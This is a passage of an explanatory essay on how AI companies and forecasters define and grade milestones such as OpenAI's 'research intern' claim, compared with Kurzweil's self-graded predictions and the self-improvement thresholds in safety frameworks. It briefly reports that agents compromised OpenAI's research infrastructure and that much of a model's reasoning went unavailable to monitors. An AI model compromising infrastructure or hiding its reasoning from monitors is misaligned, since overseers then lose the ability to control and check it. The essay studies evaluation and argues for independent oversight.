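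Both sides have a point, but the investigators also kept and reported the original outcome. Their 2020 results showed no significant advantage for invasive treatment on either version of the outcome, so the dispute didn't affect the main conclusion. A planned revision is most convincing if the plan is public from the start and specifies exactly what would trigger a change. OpenAI publicly warned in 2023 that its research priorities would change, but it didn't specify a trigger.

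### Skeptics who raise the bar

Skeptics can move goalposts too, usually by making the milestone harder, which protects their claim that AI can't do research. The direction test therefore has to be based on whose position a change helps, rather than whether it makes the milestone easier.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter is a well-documented example. In the 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In February 1996, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match. Hofstadter told *The New York Times*, "I used to think chess required thought", and said it was now clear that it didn't. Deep Blue won a rematch the following year.

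Hofstadter made his test stricter after a machine had begun to pass it, and the change protected the view that machines don't think, so it fails on timing and direction. It was still a legitimate revision of a bad forecast. He said openly that he had changed his mind, and the old prediction is still in print, so anyone can mark it wrong. He also had a good independent reason. Deep Blue searched through enormous numbers of chess positions and could do nothing else, which showed that a machine could pass the test without the general intelligence it was supposed to reveal.

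Making a milestone harder is justified when a system passes the test without having the ability that people cared about, and someone can demonstrate this, for example by showing that the system fails similar tasks that require the same ability. The skeptic should also concede that the system passed the old test, and set the new one before the next system arrives. Saying that an agent's work isn't "real" research is not enough, because words like "real", "true" and "genuine" can be used to dismiss any success without identifying what was missing. A supporter who calls a system a "true" AI researcher is being equally vague.

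Another good reason to make a test harder is that a test everyone passes no longer measures anything. Epoch AI openly made its October test harder for this reason when it dropped the chart-making task. But if scores stay level while a test gets harder, the models are improving, so a skeptic who cited those scores as proof that AI had stalled would be moving the goalposts.

### The tests applied to the three cases

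OpenAI's definition of the intern does worst on timing, because it came out on the same day as the result. The change of alignment target does worst on preservation, because OpenAI has neither dropped the 2023 goal nor reported its progress. If OpenAI says in July 2027 that it has not solved superintelligence alignment, and explains why it turned to automating research, it will have made a documented revision, though a late one. If it instead presents its AI researcher as fulfilling the 2023 goal, a critic will have nearly all the evidence needed to show goalpost-moving, but not proof of motive.

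For the restated dates, the table uses the AI Futures Project's forecasts, since OpenAI has not changed its March 2028 date.

| Test | Intern's definition | Change of alignment target | AI Futures Project's restated dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Fails: published with the result | Unclear: 21 months before the deadline, but OpenAI knew its own progress | Passes: revised before the milestones arrived or the old median dates passed |
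| Disclosure | Partly passes: definition is public, but not set beside the earlier wordings | Partly passes: new targets are public, but OpenAI hasn't said what became of the old one | Passes: dated and explained |
| Direction | Favors OpenAI: among the easier readings | Probably favors OpenAI: building a system is easier than also solving the problem with it | Mixed: later in 2025, earlier in 2026 |
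| Independent reason | None given for choosing this reading | Partial: automated research could help alignment, but that doesn't explain dropping the deadline | Passes: new measurements and corrected errors |
| Original preserved | Partly passes: linked, but not scored on other readings | Fails so far: not withdrawn, but no verdict or progress report | Passes: old forecasts remain public |
| Evidence of motive | **Missing** | **Missing**: the team's breakup has several possible explanations | **Missing**, but little in the record suggests self-protection |
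| Verdict | A late and lenient sharpening; goalpost-moving not shown | An unexplained change of subject; goalpost-moving not shown | Documented revision |

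## Who decides that a milestone has been met

A company can leave its original target on record and still grade itself too generously. OpenAI set the intern goal, defined it, took the measurements and announced that it had passed. Gear Live thinks the measurements are probably accurate, but points out that nobody outside OpenAI can check them.

In OpenAI's defense, nobody else could have judged in September whether the intern milestone had been met. The evidence is in logs of what researchers asked agents to do with the company's code and unreleased models, which OpenAI has commercial and security reasons to keep private. If companies could announce only what outsiders had verified, the public would know much less about how they use agents. OpenAI says it published its early results partly to encourage other companies to disclose theirs and to help the field agree on measurement standards.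 It also included facts that make it look bad, such as the discovery in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

OpenAI goes further and supports requiring AI companies to report publicly on their progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Under such a requirement, a company could not stop reporting when its results were disappointing. But it would still judge its own progress, since it would choose what to measure and what counts as passing.

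Self-grading can mislead even if nobody falsifies anything. The company has to decide which tasks count as research, which outcomes are too uncertain to include, and how much help an intern may have. Each choice may be reasonable, but if they all favor the company, the grade can be far too high.

Gear Live suggests watching OpenAI's products instead. If better models arrive faster than they used to, AI is probably speeding up AI research. Anyone can check release dates, but those dates wouldn't settle the intern claim. More chips could also bring better models sooner, and something else could hold up releases even if OpenAI had a good intern.

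### Kurzweil's grades and other people's

The inventor Ray Kurzweil provides the best-documented comparison between a technology forecaster's own grades and those of outsiders. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He rated 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong, a success rate of 86 percent if "essentially correct" counts. In another count, reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he divided the same book into 108 predictions and rated 102 of them, or 94 percent, entirely or essentially correct.

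Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, wanted people other than Kurzweil to judge the predictions. He split them into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Nine of the 18 volunteers submitted ratings, 531 in total. Each worked through the statements in a different random order, so they couldn't choose the ones they already had opinions about. A separate group on Youtopia, a website where volunteers earned points, chose their own statements and produced another 204 ratings. The table compares the results in Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) with Kurzweil's count of 147.

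| Grader | True or mostly true | Partly true, or cannot decide | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |

The two outside groups differ by 12 percentage points in the share they rated true, but Kurzweil's share is 44 points above the higher of theirs. Undecided ratings can't explain that gap, because counting all of them as true would bring the two groups to only 54 and 43 percent.

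Much of the gap probably comes from how Kurzweil reads the predictions. One was that most portable computers would not have keyboards, and Kurzweil counts music players and cameras as portable computers. Another was that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry, which Kurzweil considers true partly because people wore iPods on their sleeves. Kurzweil also counts predictions that were a few years late as "essentially correct", reasoning that the book made its predictions by decade. These readings all favor Kurzweil, which isn't surprising in a reply to critics. Some of the answers are also good. Critics had marked translating telephones as a failure, but Kurzweil points out that translation apps were popular on several kinds of phone by December 2009.

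Armstrong's instructions to the volunteers were stricter about vagueness. He told them not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt, and to count a prediction only if someone who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it. He was more lenient about dates, and allowed two extra years for every prediction to come true. Someone who followed different rules could have given Kurzweil a better or worse grade without being biased.

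Readers of Armstrong's results also objected that volunteers who don't follow technology closely may not know that a product exists, and will then mark a true prediction false. One commenter proposed showing the volunteers Kurzweil's arguments and seeing how many ratings changed. This would also help in judging any company's claim, because it separates disagreements about facts from disagreements about words.

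The volunteers also disagreed with each other, and only 59 percent of the ratings from Armstrong's nine volunteers were a plain "true" or "false". A reader who looked at the raw data thought these nine agreed less than the Youtopia volunteers, who agreed fairly well on the 33 statements that had a second opinion. But the reader cautioned that disagreement is easier to notice when three or more people rate the same statement.

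Even raters who agree on every judgment can produce a misleading total. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, which gives Kurzweil one success out of two even though the bolder prediction failed.

Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". Armstrong's later follow-up, *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, described the 2009 results as roughly evenly divided between right and wrong, which he thought was pretty good for ten-year predictions. So an inflated grade doesn't mean the work is bad. We can't infer from one futurist's record how much OpenAI inflated its grade, if it did. But outsiders accepted at most about half as many of Kurzweil's predictions as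 Kurzweil did, and OpenAI had similar freedom to interpret its own words.

### Outside forecasters

Forecasting services can also judge whether a milestone has been met. FutureSearch gave a 43 percent probability to a milestone that required an "autonomous" research intern, after OpenAI had announced that it had built one. Much of the uncertainty was therefore about the milestone's wording. FutureSearch attributes the figure to "deep ambiguity" over whether the announcement meets the milestone's strict requirements, and says it lowered the estimate slightly because of the word "autonomous".

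That word is closer to Heaven's March paraphrase than to OpenAI's September definition. If the milestone has a 43 percent chance of being judged met, the skeptic who gave the intern a 20 percent chance has an expected Brier score of 0.30, only slightly better than the 0.32 of the optimist who gave it 70 percent (lower is better). A small change in the milestone's wording could therefore change which of them scores better.

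Forecasters can avoid most of this trouble by predicting whether a company will announce a milestone instead of whether it will meet it. *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*, a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, takes this approach to OpenAI's 2023 goal of aligning superintelligence, with a deadline of June 30, 2027. In December 2024, the 199 people who had answered gave a median probability of 2 percent and a mean of 4.4 percent. OpenAI had not yet set its targets for automated research, so these figures may not reflect what forecasters think now.

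Almost anyone can check whether a company has made an announcement, but this convenience has a price. OpenAI could announce a solution that doesn't work, or it could find one and keep quiet because it isn't sure. The probability of an announcement combines both possibilities with the one people care about:

P(announced) = P(solved) × P(announced if solved) + P(not solved) × P(announced if not solved)

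Suppose forecasters think OpenAI would announce success 80 percent of the time if it had a real solution and 1 percent of the time if it didn't. A 2 percent chance of an announcement then implies about a 1.3 percent chance of a solution. If they think OpenAI would announce a real solution only 30 percent of the time and would never announce a false one, the same 2 percent implies a 6.7 percent chance. We therefore can't infer much about the chance of a solution from the forecast for an announcement unless we also know how likely forecasters think the company is to announce a real solution and how likely to announce a false one.

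The Metaculus question also leaves out the judge that OpenAI chose, the machine learning and safety community, and can resolve to "yes" while that community is unconvinced. OpenAI, the company being judged, could therefore decide the outcome with a blog post. It would be better to ask two questions, one about the announcement and one that an outside panel resolves. The gap between the two forecasts would show how far people expect the company's verdict to differ from the panel's.

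### When a verdict creates obligations

Declaring the intern goal met brought OpenAI attention and no new duties. But large AI companies also have safety frameworks, documents that list dangerous capabilities and what the company will do if a model reaches them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include automated AI research in theirs. A company can therefore gain both by declaring a research goal met and by declaring a similar safety threshold unmet.

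OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the associated risks before releasing a model that reaches a High threshold. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal group of OpenAI leaders makes recommendations to the company's senior leadership. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model if the model was far enough from the thresholds, or if Anthropic had put stricter safeguards in place and checked that they were enough.

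The table compares the intern goal with three thresholds. The wording of OpenAI's threshold comes from *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level*, a prediction market that quotes it.

| Goal or threshold | What has to be true | Company's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern | A system can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Met, September 2026 |
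| OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement | The effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Not reached by GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| Anthropic's lower threshold for AI research, 2025 | A model can fully automate entry-level AI research work | Not reached by Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
| Google DeepMind's two levels for machine learning research | One level covers automating research and the other covers accelerating it | Neither reached by Gemini 4 Argon, by October 2026 |

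The market on OpenAI's threshold resolves "as reported by OpenAI", so it has the same weakness as the Metaculus question. So does FutureSearch's estimate of about a 31 percent chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing one of its thresholds before the end of 2027. A forecaster who is sure that a model will cross the threshold could still give a low probability if they doubt that the company will report it.

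### How Anthropic changed its threshold

Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI research several times and lists the changes publicly. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level AI research work, and the higher level if it could dramatically speed up "effective scaling", which roughly means growth in computing power combined with better ways of using it.

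In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but said that ruling it out confidently was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it published a complete rewrite of its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) described a threshold in terms of compressing two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. A company could automate all of its entry-level research without doubling its progress, because it might still be short of chips or senior researchers' time. Someone who used only the doubling test would therefore probably consider the threshold unmet for longer.

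Readers then noticed that "doubling" could refer to researchers' productivity or to the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) clarified that the company meant the overall rate of progress. If agents doubled every researcher's productivity but most experiments had to wait for chips, that rate might rise by only a third.

Anthropic considered this a clarification that didn't significantly change the policy, and it is a fair way to make an ambiguous phrase more precise. But the reading Anthropic chose is probably the harder one to meet, and making a safety threshold harder to meet postpones a company's own obligations. The choice may soon matter, because METR's estimate of 1.9 times the historical rate for Anthropic's models is close to a doubling, though not necessarily compared with 2018 to 2024.

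These changes count as documented revisions because Anthropic dated and explained them and kept the old versions online. The timing is still somewhat suspicious, since the rewrite came just as it was becoming hard to rule out that the old test had been met.

Anthropic also made its own verdict less important by promising to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It kept this promise for Opus 4.6. This is a good approach because a company that does much of the required work either way gains less by deciding that a model falls just short.

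### OpenAI's two verdicts on the same model

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated September 3, Astra does not reach the High threshold for self-improvement. Yet three days later, OpenAI announced that it had met the intern goal, and according to Latent Space, Pachocki called Astra the intern he had wanted.

The two verdicts are compatible. A mid-career engineer is much more capable than an intern, so a company could have an excellent AI intern without having the equivalent of a mid-career engineer for every researcher. The definitions also differ in that the intern goal concerns what a system can do, while the High threshold concerns how much it helps the whole research staff.

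But OpenAI's evidence for each verdict would have suited the other one better. It supported the intern claim largely with data on how heavily its researchers use agents, which is relevant to the agents' effect on its staff. It assessed the High threshold with five tests of Astra's abilities, such as training a small language model faster or writing efficient code for OpenAI's own chips. These tests show whether a model has skills that could speed up research but don't measure whether OpenAI's researchers are getting more done.

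OpenAI also seems to have demanded more reliability for the High threshold than for the intern milestone. One test used 41 real bugs that had taken experienced OpenAI researchers hours or days to fix, and Astra scored 78 percent, equivalent to 32 of the 41. OpenAI called this a meaningful improvement, but noted that models still solve "only a subset" of such problems and that the score was below its indicative threshold for High. The intern definition doesn't specify a success rate, so solving a subset was enough to meet it.

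OpenAI's text does not give the score that would have counted as High on the debugging test. It does give thresholds for biology, often based on expert performance. On one test of fixing laboratory protocols, for example, the threshold was 36.4 percent, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored above the threshold on three of its four biology tests for the High level, and as a precaution OpenAI treated the model as High. A similar precaution would have been reasonable for self-improvement, which is hard to measure.

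In the staff survey in OpenAI's November report, the median respondent would trade 40 percent of their team for the best agents, which suggests that the High threshold may not be far off. If a team of ten would give up four people, the remaining six must expect to do about as much with the agents as ten did without them. The agents would then add the equivalent of two thirds of a person to each of the six, roughly what a good assistant might add. Staff answered this hypothetical question after OpenAI had judged Astra, so it doesn't show that the September verdict was wrong. But a survey like this measures what the threshold describes more directly than a debugging test does.

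OpenAI does not always choose the convenient verdict. In April 2025 it judged that its o3 and o4-mini models were below High in all three categories it tracks. By the time of the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it was treating its new models as High in biology and cybersecurity, though not in self-improvement. It then declared Astra Critical in cybersecurity. Early evidence for that verdict had led OpenAI to restrict work on Astra, and in the week after it did so, the share of chips allocated to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59 percent. Other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity, so the restrictions slowed work on Astra much more than they slowed research in general.

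The security company Irregular tested Astra's hacking abilities and the nonprofit SecureBio tested its knowledge of biology, but OpenAI lists no outside evaluation of self-improvement. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* pointed out in May 2026 that the same was true of an earlier model, GPT-5.5. The article argues that companies with large commercial interests should not certify these thresholds themselves.

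OpenAI's two sets of verdicts will be easier to compare by March 2028. In an essay published on OpenAI's website the same weekend as the intern announcement, Pachocki wrote of a "strong expectation" that progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement. An automated AI researcher that delivers larger projects should help OpenAI's staff at least as much as a mid-career assistant would, provided there are enough copies for all of them. If OpenAI says it has built one and still reports that no model has reached High, it will have to explain how both can be true.

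### What an independent judge would need

An independent judge of the intern claim would need a written definition that includes a success rate and a limit on human help. The judge should hear from OpenAI and its critics, then settle the definition before seeing any results.

The judge would also need the full list of tasks that researchers delegated, including those with uncertain outcomes, and should choose which ones to check. Suppose the judge draws 100 tasks at random from those that would take a person 16 to 40 hours and finds that agents completed 35 without help. The margin of error would be about nine percentage points, so the true rate would very probably be below half. If checking a task takes four hours, two experts could each check all 100 in about ten working weeks. The judge could then publish how often the experts disagreed along with the verdict.

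Some of this requires records that OpenAI may not keep, such as how much time people spent helping. The estimates of how long a task would take a person also need checking, ideally by paying skilled researchers to do some of the tasks without AI.

Outside testers don't always get enough access. The UK's AI Security Institute studied how easily people could monitor Astra's reasoning, but it had limited time and couldn't finish testing the model as an agent. In long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80 percent of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing. A judge of research agents would need more than the institute had, including permission to read confidential work and to publish an unfavorable verdict without the company's approval.

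Anthropic has built part of such a system for its reports on the risks of its models. Since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can request an outside review and must approve the reviewers Anthropic proposes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers how to select reviewers, what access they get and what their reviews should contain. OpenAI could let a similar body appoint the judge for its March 2028 goal, well before anyone knows the result.

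OpenAI's High threshold would be harder to judge than the intern milestone, because it compares researchers with how they worked in 2024. The judge could take agents away from a random group of researchers for a month and compare their output with everyone else's. But people who have relied on agents for a year may work more slowly without them than they did in 2024, and the comparison would then overstate how useful the agents are. The judge would also have to decide whether to count experiments, finished projects or better models. METR (2025) found significant disagreement about what measurements of AI's research abilities imply, so two independent judges could reach different verdicts from the same data.
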